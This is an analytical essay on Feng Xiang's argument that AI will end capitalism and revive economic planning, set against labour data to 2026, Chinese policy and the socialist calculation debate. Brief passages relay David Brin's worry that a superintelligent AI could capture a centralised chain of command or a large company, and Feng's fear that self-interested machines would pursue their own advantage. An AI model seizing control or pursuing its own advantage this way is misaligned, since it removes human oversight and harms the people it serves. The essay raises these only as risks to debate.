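# Feng Xiang's claim that AI will end capitalism and make economic planning work

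## What Feng Xiang argued, and where

Feng Xiang is a professor of law at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In May 2018 he published an essay in English, fewer than a thousand words long, arguing that artificial intelligence (AI) would end market capitalism and could make a planned economy work for the first time. The essay combines two questions that could be treated separately: what a society should do if machines take most of the jobs, and whether a state with enough computing power could run an economy without relying on markets.

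### The author and the essay

Feng holds a Harvard doctorate in medieval literature and a law degree from Yale, and he has translated *Beowulf* and much of the Bible into Chinese. *I am Alpha*, Mishra's review of Feng's 2018 book of the same name, gives his birth year as 1957. That may be a few years too late, because in *中国法治与法学出路答客问* (2015), a conversation about Chinese legal education, Feng counts himself among the youngest of the secondary-school classes of 1966 to 1968. He spent nine years of his youth farming and teaching in Yunnan, in south-west China, and says his values date from that time.

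Feng's legal training best qualifies him to criticize intellectual property law, which covers patents, copyrights and trademarks and lets owners charge others for copying. In *The End of Intellectual Property*, Feng (2012) argued that the internet and outsourcing had made these rights unenforceable, in rich countries as well as in China. Yet in the AI essay he attributes the power of future "AI oligarchs" to the intellectual property they own. The two positions are hard to reconcile, because rights that nobody can enforce would give an oligarchy little power.

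Feng's essay, *AI Will Spell The End Of Capitalism*, grew out of a talk he gave in Beijing. The event was almost certainly a workshop on AI and society that the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, held at its new China Center on 17 and 18 March 2018. The Institute's official account, *Frontiers and Futures of AI and Robotics*, covers talks on brain-like machines and nursing robots but doesn't mention Feng, so the essay is the best guide to what he said. It came out in early May in The WorldPost, a joint venture of the Institute and *The Washington Post*. The blog Boing Boing described it as new on 10 May, in *Chinese law professor*. *New Perspectives Quarterly* reprinted the essay the same year, and the Institute's magazine, Noema, keeps a copy online.

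### Plan, market and price

In every economy, people must decide what to produce, how and for whom. In a market economy, nobody makes these decisions for the whole economy. If the wheat harvest fails, flour becomes more expensive, so bakers waste less of it, some households switch to rice, and farmers elsewhere sow more wheat next season. They can all respond to the higher price without knowing that the harvest failed, which is why economists call prices signals. Adam Smith's "invisible hand" is a metaphor for the order that this buying and selling creates without anyone designing it.

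In a planned economy, a public authority, not buyers and sellers, decides what to produce and who gets it. After the same failed harvest, the authority would have to learn of the shortage, work out which uses of flour to cut, and get people to make the cuts.

China officially calls its system a socialist market economy. Markets set most prices, while the party-state owns key firms and directs the economy as a whole. Feng is partly arguing for that system in his essay, and some of the problems with his vocabulary begin there.

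### The argument from unemployment

Most of the essay is about jobs and ownership. Laid out in steps, with one premise that Feng leaves unstated, the argument goes as follows:

1. As AI spreads through the economy, it will replace human labour so widely that most people can no longer live from a job.
2. If AI stays in private hands, its owners will keep the wealth it creates.
3. Only the state can then provide what wages used to provide, and it can do so only if it owns the AI.
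4. The state should therefore nationalise AI and use the wealth to pay for universal welfare.

Feng gives no figures for the first step. He speaks of the "inevitability of mass unemployment", though the evidence on jobs is still mixed eight years later. He gives more support for the second step, saying that Google and Apple have kept profits in offshore havens to avoid tax and that Facebook, then in the middle of a scandal, had put profit above responsible citizenship. He expects that when the jobs go, the owners of the robots will reply that they answer to shareholders and are "not an employment agency or a charity". This is a fair guess, but it shows only that companies will not share the money voluntarily.

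Feng's argument depends most on the third step, which he defends least. A government could leave AI companies private, tax them heavily and give the money to the unemployed. The closest Feng comes to an answer is his remark about offshore havens. Perhaps owners this rich would always escape the tax, but he does not develop the thought. In the earlier conversation on legal education, he had listed regulation, taxation, welfare and action against corruption as the state's remedies for the inequality that private ownership produces. In the AI essay he needs to explain why those remedies will no longer be enough, and the only reason he offers is the scale of the unemployment he predicts.

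The essay also makes an argument for nationalisation that does not depend on job losses. Feng compares AI to nuclear and biochemical weapons and concludes that no individual or company should have exclusive control of cutting-edge technology or of "core AI platforms". He also expects robots to fight over market share globally, with results as disastrous as the imperialist wars. If the comparison with weapons holds, it would justify state control of the most dangerous systems even at full employment, but not the takeover of every firm that uses AI to sort parcels. Universal welfare would have to be funded from ordinary commercial uses of that kind.

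Feng assumes that a government that owns the AI will share the proceeds. His evidence is that Alibaba and Tencent, China's big private internet companies, operate under state monitoring and do not regard themselves as beyond social control. Boing Boing called the idea provocative but chauvinistic because it takes for granted that China's system will get rid of its corruption and its own oligarchs once there is plenty for everyone. Feng's earlier writing supports this objection. In 2012 he wrote that China "by and large has abandoned socialism to embrace capitalism", and put the private sector's share of national output at 70%. In 2018 he described China's economy as aiming to serve the whole population rather than a small elite, but he did not explain what had changed.

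### The argument from computing power

The claim about planning is much shorter. It needs something like these steps:

1. The main justification for markets is that price signals coordinate an economy better than any planner could.
2. AI can manage complex systems by processing huge amounts of data through feedback loops.
3. A national economy is a system of this kind, and the data needed to run it are available without market prices.
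4. AI is therefore a real alternative to price signals, and a planned economy can work.

A feedback loop is a cycle of measuring, acting and correcting. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature, turns the heating on or off, and reads the temperature again. Feng seems to think AI could regulate the supply of flour or steel in the same way.

Feng asserts the second step and the conclusion, hints at the first step, and omits the third. The whole argument occupies two sentences in different parts of the essay. In the earlier one, he writes that a working planned economy "could at last be achievable" if AI allocates resources rationally and if feedback loops can make up for the failings of the invisible hand while sharing the wealth fairly. In the later one, he drops these conditions and writes that AI already offers "for the first time, a real alternative to the market signals". The paragraphs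 in between deal with Facebook, tax havens and satanic mills, and do not show that either condition holds.

Feng also does not describe a mechanism. An economy has no single setting to choose, as a thermostat does, and he does not say what the system would aim at or who would choose the aim. He does not say what a factory manager would receive in place of a price, or what would happen if the manager ignored it. Economists had argued over these questions since the 1920s, but he mentions none of them, including Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek, who thought planners could not do without market prices, and Oskar Lange, who thought they could.

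The two arguments don't depend on each other. Unemployment gives Feng a political motive for change, but it doesn't help planners decide how much steel to make. A state could own every AI company in the country, sell their services at market prices and send each citizen a cheque. That would be nationalised AI with universal welfare, but without any planning of output. Equally, if AI could replace prices, it could do so in a country where everyone had a job.

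### Two meanings of planning

Feng's wording fits two different kinds of planned economy. On the stronger reading, AI replaces market prices as the means of allocating resources. On the weaker reading, the market and its prices remain, and the state uses AI and ownership to steer firms and share out wealth.

Some of Feng's phrases fit only the stronger reading, such as "a planned economy that actually works", at least if "planned economy" has its usual sense, and his reference to an alternative to market signals. But he also says that history is moving "a step closer to a planned market economy", and he looks forward to a time when "the state controls the market", which requires that a market still exist. In another passage he says that AI will end "market dominance", which is compatible with there being plenty of markets. His sentence about the invisible hand is ambiguous, because supplanting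 its "imperfections" with feedback loops could mean either repairing it or getting rid of it.

The claim is harder to defend on the stronger reading, because Feng then has to answer Mises and Hayek. On the weaker reading he mostly does not, but it is hard to see what is new. Governments have long owned companies, collected statistics and steered investment while leaving prices in place, and China officially describes itself as doing so now. The weaker reading also reduces the end of capitalism to the end of private ownership in one very important industry.

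Perhaps the phrases describe stages. China's present system would come first, with the state taking over AI and using it to direct the market. Full planning would follow once the machines were good enough. Talk of a "step closer" and of China leading the way to a "new stage of human development" fits this reading, but Feng never sets it out or says how an economy would move from one stage to the next.

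### The Chinese book and the 2019 lecture

Feng's Chinese book *I am Alpha* (我是阿尔法), published in Beijing in 2018, is a collection of loosely connected essays on law and AI. Its title comes from the Book of Revelation. According to Mishra, Feng sees the rise of AI and the decline of intellectual property as a single opportunity for China to build a legal system from its own history instead of copying Western models. He likens intellectual property to a peacock's tail, good for prestige but not much use. In Mishra's summary, the closing chapter, on humans and machines, describes a society in which AI does the labour, the state owns and guides the AI, everyone shares the abundance, and people are free for intellectual and creative work. Mishra finds this naively optimistic. As summarised, the vision covers ownership and sharing but doesn't explain what would replace prices. The only passage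 Mishra quotes when discussing this vision comes from Feng's English essay, so it isn't independent evidence of what the Chinese book says.

Feng was more explicit about planning in a public lecture in Shanghai on 20 April 2019, "Who's Afraid of Artificial Intelligence?". A week later, the newspaper *Wenhui* printed an edited text as *人工智能让我们害怕什么？* (2019), or "What does artificial intelligence make us fear?". This is the only printed version of the lecture, and some of the jumps in its argument may come from the editing.

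Near the end Feng describes two directions society could take. In one, companies dominate daily life through monopolies built on intellectual property. In the other, the state nationalises data and takes a deep part in making the rules, and in that sense, he says, a communist society becomes entirely possible. He then refers to a Soviet mathematician who won the Nobel prize in economics, apparently Leonid Kantorovich, and concludes that the planned economy was merely unsuited to an age of undeveloped technology and does not belong to the past. In future, he thinks, people may be able to plan very thoroughly, taking every individual's needs into account.

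This is closer to the stronger reading than anything in the English essay. Feng also makes a testable historical claim, that planning failed because the technology was lacking. But the support is again thin. Right after the sentence about everyone's needs, Feng observes that experts consider driverless cars far safer than human drivers. A driverless car takes its passenger to a destination the passenger has chosen, whereas planning for a whole population requires choosing among millions of conflicting goals.

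Most of the lecture is about a different danger, which Feng calls hard rules. His example is the iron railing in the middle of a Chinese road. The authorities could teach drivers the law and appeal to their good sense, but a railing is cheaper and nobody can argue with it. He says smartphones work the same way. The company writes the terms, the user taps "agree" or goes without, and no legislature has debated them. He considers this business model the exact opposite of intellectual property, since the company gives its product away and collects personal data in return. This explains the platforms' power better than the 2018 essay did, although by the end of the lecture he goes back to blaming intellectual property.

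The remedy does not follow as easily as he suggests. If hard rules are a problem because people cannot contest them, they are still a problem when the state writes them into devices. Feng himself warns that once machines take a large part in legislation, the rules will become too complex for any human to disentangle, and only another machine will be able to contest them. The same worry would surely apply to an AI's plan for a whole economy. Elsewhere in the lecture he says that governments will intervene in business far more than they did in the industrial age, and that this is bad for a healthy socialist market economy. Yet he also wants the state to control the market, and the printed text does not reconcile the two positions.

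In the discussion afterwards, a student asked whether machines should decide who lives and dies in a car crash. Feng answered that people have different interests, so machines will learn different values depending on who trains them. He said that the first principle of capitalist society is self-interest, and that machines that learned it would pursue their own advantage, like the rational agents of economics textbooks. This, he said, would be the beginning of humanity's destruction. The fear gives him another reason to take AI away from private companies, but his argument is weaker because he did not explain why ministries and state firms, which have interests of their own, would train their machines any differently.

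### Jack Ma and the Chinese discussion

Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, suggested before Feng did that data might bring planning back. He predicted in a speech that the planned economy would grow over the next three decades. In the English version given in Mises Wire's *Will “Big Data” Make a Centrally Planned Economy Possible?*, he compared the new data to "an X-ray machine and a CT machine for the world economy" and thought it might make it possible to find the invisible hand.

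Ma's prediction is an awkward precedent for Feng. Ma was exactly the kind of data billionaire whose power Feng wanted to curb, and the data in question were largely records of market activity, with people shopping on Taobao and paying through Alipay. Finding the invisible hand in such records is also a more modest ambition than replacing it.

Others in China took up the question in the same year. The economist Xu (2018) concluded in *人工智能、工业革命与制度* that AI could not make a new kind of planned economy possible. Kou (2018), an economist at Fudan University, was more sympathetic to Feng's view in *AI已经到来，共产主义还会远吗?* ("AI has arrived, can communism be far off?"). Like Feng, he starts from machines replacing human labour in all large-scale production. He says people could then do what AI cannot do, retreat into markets too small for AI to bother with, or reach the condition Marx described, in which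 people want to work for its own sake. Kou says society can reach that last outcome only if it first resolves the conflict between social production and private ownership. He tells readers that they may take the article as economics or as science fiction.

Five years later, a Chinese economist described more specifically the hybrid that Feng had mentioned in passing. *市场型计划经济* (He, 2023) calls it a "market-typed planned economy" and distinguishes it from a pure market, a mixture of plan and market, and the old kind of planning in which officials made up the numbers. Its basic condition is that firms, not a planning ministry, can obtain complete information. He adds that the idea will have no practical application for a long time.

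## Whether job losses from AI lead to state ownership

Feng expected AI to cause mass unemployment, its owners to keep the gains, and the state to take over because nothing else would work. Eight years later, mass unemployment has not arrived, although young people have found it harder to get office jobs since 2022. If mass unemployment does come, governments will have several ways to share the wealth without owning the AI companies.

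### Jobs in late 2026

The US unemployment rate fell to 4.0% in November 2026, which is low by historical standards, but it fell because the labour force shrank. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the labour force shrank by about 178,000 and the number of jobs by 6,000. The rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so AI could in theory push people out of work for good without raising it. There is little sign of that yet. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker said job growth had averaged 47,000 a month over three months. He said most estimates suggest this is enough to keep unemployment from rising, with net immigration close to zero.

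Employment can also fall in particular groups without much change in a national rate. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, using the payroll company ADP's records on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could take over. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups.

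Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The losses were in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising in those where people mainly use it to support their own work.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Part of the gap opened before ChatGPT was released, it narrows when they control for education, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms. AI probably explains some of the gap, but nobody can yet say how much.

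*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a larger estimate from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two American research groups. They calculated that the US would have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs if the growth trend of 2005 to 2019 had continued. It has 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the old trend would have continued, and the researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. White-collar employment has actually fallen by about 700,000 jobs since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million.

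The French evidence looks similar. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in the occupations most exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts also ended, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

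The link to AI is weaker in Canada. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, even in occupations where AI could do much of the work. A later study by the same agency, covered in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. But the Bank of Canada reports that people who have lost jobs in highly exposed occupations increasingly struggle to find another.

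Feng's forecast has not come true so far, but it has not failed either, because he gave no date. The studies cover AI as companies used it up to the middle of 2026, so they can't show what would happen if machines could do nearly everything an office worker does. Kou, the Fudan economist who shares many of Feng's premises, illustrates this point with a chicken that learns to expect food when the farmer rings a bell, until one Christmas the farmer rings it and kills the chicken. Coachmen and weavers found other work when machines replaced them, and people who expect the same with AI may be making the chicken's mistake. The analogy is a good reason not to rely on the historical pattern, but it gives no reason to expect the pattern to break this year.

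### Who keeps the gains

Some evidence suggests that the gains from AI are going to owners, but it is less settled than the evidence on hiring. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that employment in a group of white-collar industries that produce more than 40% of US output has fallen 1.9% since November 2022, while their output has kept growing. The owners may have kept the gains, but some could also have gone to customers through lower prices or to the remaining staff through higher pay.

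*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compares pay and employment in 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, before and after AI came into wide use. Real wage growth fell by 6.7% in the occupations that used AI most, with no detectable effect on employment. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, suggest that firms are capturing the gains from AI by holding wages down. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found nearly the reverse, with firms adjusting the number of young workers and leaving base pay alone. Both could be partly right, since the studies cover different workers and measure exposure to AI differently.

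Kou gives a theoretical reason to expect the owners' share to grow. In the usual economic account, tools and workers complement each other. A woodcutter with a sharper axe cuts more wood, so his labour is worth more and his wage rises. Kou says this is why labour's share of income stayed roughly constant through earlier waves of technology. An intelligent robot is different because it does a worker's job, but the income goes to the robot's owner. Suppose a robot that can replace one worker costs 200,000 yuan and the interest rate is 5%. Leaving aside power and repairs, the robot costs its owner 10,000 yuan a year, and no employer will pay a worker more than that for the same job. Further investment adds more robots instead of making workers scarcer, so output grows without raising wages.

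Kou thinks AI sharpens the conflict Marx saw between social production and private ownership, because it makes large-scale production more productive than ever while the income goes increasingly to whoever owns the machines. Kou adds that people would not save their jobs even if they came to enjoy work and offered to do it cheaply, because in large-scale production the average cost of AI would eventually fall below the cost of keeping a person alive.

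The argument is sound if robots can replace workers in every large-scale task. They don't yet seem able to, because employment in the payroll data has held up in the occupations where AI mainly supports people's work.

### Sharing the wealth without owning the companies

Kou concludes that the only way to keep society in balance is for everyone to own AI and share the returns. His argument supports sharing the returns, but like Feng, he doesn't show why taxes on private AI companies could not fund this.

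Rich countries already differ greatly in how much they redistribute. Ova (2026) uses OECD figures for 2019 to compare three of these countries in *Crisis without Collapse*, a theory of why capitalism has survived so many predictions of its end. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 if everyone has the same income to 1 if one person has all of it.

| Country | Gini before taxes and benefits | Gini after taxes and benefits |
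|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.505 | 0.395 |
| United Kingdom | 0.508 | 0.366 |
| Finland | 0.512 | 0.273 |

Inequality before taxes and benefits is almost the same in the three countries, but taxes and benefits reduce it more than twice as much in Finland as in the United States. Ova warns that this similarity partly reflects pensions and patterns of employment. A retired Finn living on a state pension, for example, has almost no market income and so counts as very poor before benefits. Still, the differences after taxes and benefits are large, and none of the three countries had to abolish private ownership to reduce inequality.

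Governments can also own part of an industry without running it. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue, while private companies pump the oil. A public fund could similarly hold shares in AI companies. According to Irwin and Brown, Gene Sperling, an adviser to three US presidents, wants to spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on jobs in caregiving, education and public services, so that people need not rely on cash payments.

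Feng would probably reply that the owners will never let this happen. He says that Western law protects private property above all else, and that its loopholes let the technology companies escape their social obligations. This worry is serious because Finland taxes a population that mostly works for wages, which are easier to tax than profits that a company can book in another country. If most income came from AI, the state would have to collect taxes from the people best able to avoid them.

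But owners who can block a tax can surely block the seizure of their companies, which would cost them far more. And a state strong enough to take over the companies is strong enough to tax them. Feng needs a case in which a state can nationalise a company but can't tax it. The best candidate is perhaps a company that can move its profits abroad but not its data centres. A government could seize the data centres once instead of chasing the profits every year. Even then, it could take a block of shares and leave the rest in private hands. Feng wavers on this in his essay. He also predicts that regulating private companies will become necessary, which assumes that they will still exist.

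Feng also expects mass unemployment to create political demand for nationalisation. In Ova's model, people join a revolt only after a sharp fall in their living standards, and the chance of revolt passes within roughly four to nine years as they get used to being poorer. The model is speculative, but if it is roughly right, gradual job losses might never produce the crisis Feng expects. Firms that stop recruiting graduates, for example, cause hardship without a wave of dismissals to protest against.

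### The safety argument and Brin's objection

Feng's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons doesn't depend on any of these figures, but the history of nuclear technology supports a narrower policy than the one he proposes. The United States made nuclear materials a government monopoly in 1946. In 1954 it let private companies build and run power stations under licence, but kept the weapons under government control. A government could likewise take control of the most dangerous AI systems and license the rest. AI may also be harder to contain than uranium, because anyone can copy a model once its developer has published it, and nationalising the developer afterwards would not recover the copies.

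The science fiction writer David Brin replied to Feng within weeks, arguing that state control is also dangerous. In *Central Control over AI... and everything else*, Brin (2018) accepts that AI may destroy people's livelihoods and that private owners may gain far too much power. But he sees little difference between rule by an owner caste and rule by a party elite. Both put a small group beyond criticism, and criticism is the only cure he knows for a ruler's mistakes. He adds that if an AI became much cleverer than its masters, it could take over a single chain of command more easily, because it would need to capture only the top. He would prefer to break up concentrations of power, force owners to identify themselves, and give every citizen shares in the means of production.

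Brin is unfair to Feng in places. Feng's essay does not call for a "party-guided proletarian revolution", for example. But Brin's main objection is good, because Feng asks who will restrain the companies and never who will restrain the state. The risk of capture is less one-sided than Brin suggests, since an AI could also take over a large company, and competing companies might each cut corners on safety to win. Brin's proposal at least gives outsiders a chance to notice when something has gone wrong.

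### China's companies since 2018

Feng thought China had largely solved this problem, because the state monitored companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. The state has since shown that it can discipline them. In October 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, criticised financial regulators in a speech. In November the authorities halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. The following April the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, or 4% of its 2019 sales in China, for forcing merchants to choose between its shopping sites and its rivals'.

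This partly vindicates Feng, since few Western governments could have moved so fast. But the regulator found that the abuse had gone on since 2015, so Alibaba was breaking the law when Feng cited it as his example of a company under social control. State control also doesn't ensure that the public shares the wealth. Divided among China's population, the fine comes to about 13 yuan per person.

In his 2019 lecture, Feng imagined the state nationalising data. Beijing has moved away from that idea and is trying to create a market in data under its own supervision. Two 2021 laws gave the authorities wide powers over how companies store personal and sensitive data and send it abroad. But in December 2022 the central leadership published twenty measures that separate the rights to hold data, process it and sell products made from it, so that companies can trade in it. Since 2024, accounting rules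 have let companies record data as an asset on their balance sheets.

The "AI Plus" plan, which China's State Council issued in August 2025, follows the same approach. It aims for more than 70% uptake of AI devices and software agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and it sets out how AI should spread through industry, science and public services. It does not transfer AI companies to state ownership.

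Under the plan, officials are also to assess the risks to employment and steer innovation towards uses that create jobs. In January 2026 the labour ministry said it was preparing a policy on AI and employment. A month earlier, Beijing's labour authorities had publicised the case of a map-data worker whose employer dismissed him after automating his job. Arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful because adopting AI was the company's own business decision, not an unforeseeable change in circumstances. These measures are meant to keep people in paid work, whereas Feng looked forward to AI freeing the great majority of people from wage labour.

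The leading Chinese AI developers were still mostly private at the start of 2026. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, has shareholders around the world. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund run by its founder, Liang Wenfeng. Zhipu and MiniMax sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026. But the state owns parts of the industry. City government funds have invested in Zhipu, which began at Feng's university, and in 2021 a state-backed company took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and a board seat. Such stakes give officials influence and information, but private owners keep most of the profits.

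In all this the state is directing a market, which falls well short of nationalisation. Feng could answer that the takeover will come later, when unemployment forces it. But China already has the strong state he asks for, and it has so far chosen to let private companies compete, perhaps because competition has produced good models.

Kou recognises that even full public ownership would leave open how to run the economy. He wants everyone to own AI, but he doesn't believe that a plan can replace the market. He argues that planners would rely on data about people's behaviour, and would learn nothing new from it if everyone followed the plan exactly. If people departed from the plan, the data would be informative but the plan would not be working. Kou calls this dilemma insoluble, which is probably too strong. A state could tell factories what to make, let households buy what they liked, and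 learn from what went unsold.

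## The calculation debate and Soviet planning

Kou's puzzle about what planners can learn from their own plan is part of a much older argument. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that planners without market prices could not tell a cheap way of producing something from an expensive one. Economists have argued about this ever since, in what they call the socialist calculation debate, and for about sixty of those years the Soviet Union ran a planned economy. Feng remarked in 2019 that planning had merely come before the technology it needed, which is both a position in the debate and a claim about Soviet history.

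### Mises on goods that nobody sells

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) accepted that a socialist state could have money and something like shops. In his sketch, citizens receive coupons for consumer goods and swap what they don't want. An exchange rate emerges, such as five cigarettes for one cigar, and officials can adjust production to it. They can also decide broadly what they want, say 1,000 hectolitres of wine rather than 500 of oil.

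The trouble starts with capital goods, the machines, materials and buildings that people use to make other things:

1. If the community owns all capital goods, nobody buys or sells them.
2. Goods that nobody buys or sells have no market prices.
3. Without those prices, planners cannot add up the costs of different ways of producing in a common unit.
4. They therefore cannot tell which way is cheapest.

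Mises illustrates the calculation problem with a new railway line, which would make some transport cheaper but use up iron, coal, labour and machines. An accountant can use prices to compare the savings with the costs. Planners without prices would have only quantities in different units, such as tonnes and hours, which they couldn't subtract from one another, so they would have to decide whether to build the line on a vague estimate.

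Many socialists of the time wanted to count in hours of labour instead. Mises replied with an example of two products that each take ten hours of labour in total. The first needs eight hours of direct work and two units of a raw material that takes an hour per unit to obtain. The second needs nine hours of direct work and one unit of the material. The two are equal in labour hours, but the first uses twice as much of the material, which matters if the material is scarce.

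Mises's argument is weakest where it assumes that only exchange between owners can supply the common unit. He considers letting a state coal syndicate sell to a state iron syndicate, but asserts, with little proof, that no price can form unless each syndicate owns its means of production.

Mises also explains that state firms in a market economy can keep proper accounts because private firms around them buy and sell the same things. A Chinese state steelmaker that buys ore at world prices is in this position, so Mises's argument counts against Feng only if Feng means planning without market prices.

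### Lange's planning board

In 1908 the Italian economist Enrico Barone had already shown that the right prices for a collectivist state are the solution to a large system of simultaneous equations, though he doubted that anyone could solve it in practice. Hayek (1935) published Barone's essay and Mises's in an English collection. He and the British economist Lionel Robbins argued that nobody could, in practice, solve thousands of equations at once.

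The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that this was unnecessary. In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, Lange (1936) proposed keeping markets for consumer goods and labour while a central planning board set the prices of capital goods. Managers of state firms would treat these prices as fixed, choose the cheapest method of production, and expand output until one more unit cost as much as it sold for. The board would raise the prices of goods in short supply and lower those of goods in surplus.

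Robert Heilbroner, an American economist and socialist, remembered how convincing Lange's proposal had seemed during the Depression. The planning board would only have to watch its warehouses, cutting prices when stocks rose and raising them when stocks ran down. *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024) quotes his recollection that Lange was thought to have won decisively. By 1990 Heilbroner had changed his mind, and the book also quotes him writing that year that Mises had been right.

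Lange's reply depends on what counts as a price. Feiwel (1978), in *Price reform and inflation in Soviet-type economies*, explains that "price" can mean the rate at which two goods exchange on a market or, more widely, "the terms on which alternatives are offered". Lange held that planners need prices only in the wider sense. If he was right, Mises's second step is true but doesn't count against planning, because a board can announce such terms without anyone owning the goods.

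Suppose the board uses the procedure to price a single metal. Buyers want 200 − p tonnes at price p, and mines supply p tonnes, but the board knows neither formula. It starts with a price of 80 and raises it by half of any shortage it sees.

| What happens | Price | Demand | Supply | Shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The board sets its first price | 80 | 120 | 80 | 40 |
| It raises the price by half the shortage | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
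| Demand shifts to 240 − p | 100 | 140 | 100 | 40 |
| The board reacts again | 120 | 120 | 120 | 0 |

The board finds the right price in one step only because half the shortage happens to be the right amount to raise it by. If the board raised the price by the whole shortage, the price would go from 80 to 120, causing a surplus of 40, then drop back to 80 and swing between the two forever. More generally, if the board changes the price by k times the shortage, each step multiplies the distance from the right price by 1 − 2k. The price settles only if k is between 0 and 1, and that range depends on how strongly buyers and mines respond to prices.

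Lange's proposal has more trouble with the third row of the table, where demand has changed, perhaps because somebody has found a new use for the metal. The board keeps charging 100 until the shortage shows up in its warehouses. That delay might be a week for one metal, but an economy has millions of goods, many of them made to order and never stocked, so the board may have no inventory that would reveal a shortage.

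### Hayek on time and place

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that economists had been working on the wrong problem. If somebody had all the facts about resources, techniques and wants, finding the best use of the resources would be pure logic. In the metal example, this is the easy step from 200 − p = p to a price of 100. The hard part is finding out that the number is 200, and later that it has changed to 240.

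Hayek argues that nobody ever has all of these facts, because they are scattered among the people who deal with them. This is called the knowledge problem. He describes such facts as knowledge "of the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and someone in a factory knows that a machine is standing idle or that a colleague has an unused skill. Hayek says statistics can't convey this knowledge to a planner, because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in quality and location, and those differences may be what matters for the decision.

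Hayek's answer is the price system, which lets people act on one another's knowledge without sharing it, as the bakers did after the failed wheat harvest. He claims only that the system moves people in the right direction, not that the result is perfect.

Some of the knowledge in Hayek's examples is merely scattered and short-lived. Someone could report a warehouse's surplus stock if asked in time, so better communications weaken this part of the argument. Tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words or data, is harder to collect. A foreman may sense that a machine is about to fail without being able to say why. Hayek's essay relies mostly on scattered knowledge, so it is more vulnerable to advances in technology than his admirers tend to admit.

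### Lange's computer

Lange returned to the argument at the end of his life in *The Computer and the Market*, published in 1967, two years after his death. It is the closest forerunner of Feng's claim. Lange writes that if he were rewriting his old essay, he would answer Hayek and Robbins with "so what's the trouble?", because a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He calls the market a computing device "of the preelectronic age" that did the same job slowly. He argues that the market also overshoots, as business cycles show, and that each price change along the way makes some people richer and others poorer, while a computer can test prices without anyone losing money.

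He is more careful than Feng about the limits of computers. He says some economic processes may be too complex for any computer, or the machine may cost too much. He would keep consumer markets and have planners check their forecasts against what people buy. He thinks computers are most useful for long-term investment, where today's prices are a poor guide because the investment itself will change them. There was no demand for television sets, for instance, before there was a television industry. He believes computers can guide such investment in a way that markets never could.

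But Lange's 1967 proposal requires more knowledge than his 1936 one. The planning board in the 1936 proposal didn't need to know that demand was 200 − p, because it could set a price and watch how people responded. The computer needs the formula before it can start. If demand shifts to 240 − p and nobody updates the formula, the computer will wrongly return 100 again. Lange answered Hayek and Robbins's objection about solving the equations, but not Hayek's 1945 objection about getting the knowledge that goes into them.

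Mises's argument is still sometimes treated as a claim about computing power. According to Boettke and colleagues, the economist Duncan Foley wrote in 2020 that it was ironic for Mises to have made his argument just as Alan Turing and others were laying the groundwork for computers that could handle problems of this size. Turing was a child in 1920, when Mises made his argument, and Mises's objection was that the prices would not exist, not that they would take too long to compute.

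### How Gosplan balanced the plan

Gosplan, the Soviet State Planning Committee, used material balances rather than Lange's trial prices or his computer. For each important good, officials compared the supply from output, imports and stocks with the amount that other industries, builders, exporters and households would need, measuring both in physical units such as tonnes of steel. If needs exceeded supply, they had to raise output, cut a use, or tell factories to manage with less steel per tractor. They then broke the totals down into orders for ministries and plants.

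The Soviet economy had prices, but they did not guide production. *The Role of Prices in a Socialist Economy* describes them as only a subsidiary form of cost accounting. Ova doesn't consider them prices because they did not clear markets or carry information about scarcity.

Balancing is difficult because goods are used to make one another. Suppose a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, and a tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel. To supply builders with 19 more tonnes of steel, the mines must dig 9.5 more tonnes of coal, which takes another 0.95 tonnes of steel, which takes another 0.475 tonnes of coal, and so on. The totals come to 20 tonnes of steel and 10 of coal. Gosplan had to work out such totals for roughly two thousand groups of goods, for decades mostly by hand, and rarely had time for more than a few rounds of calculation. If the totals did not balance, low-priority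 users, usually households, went short.

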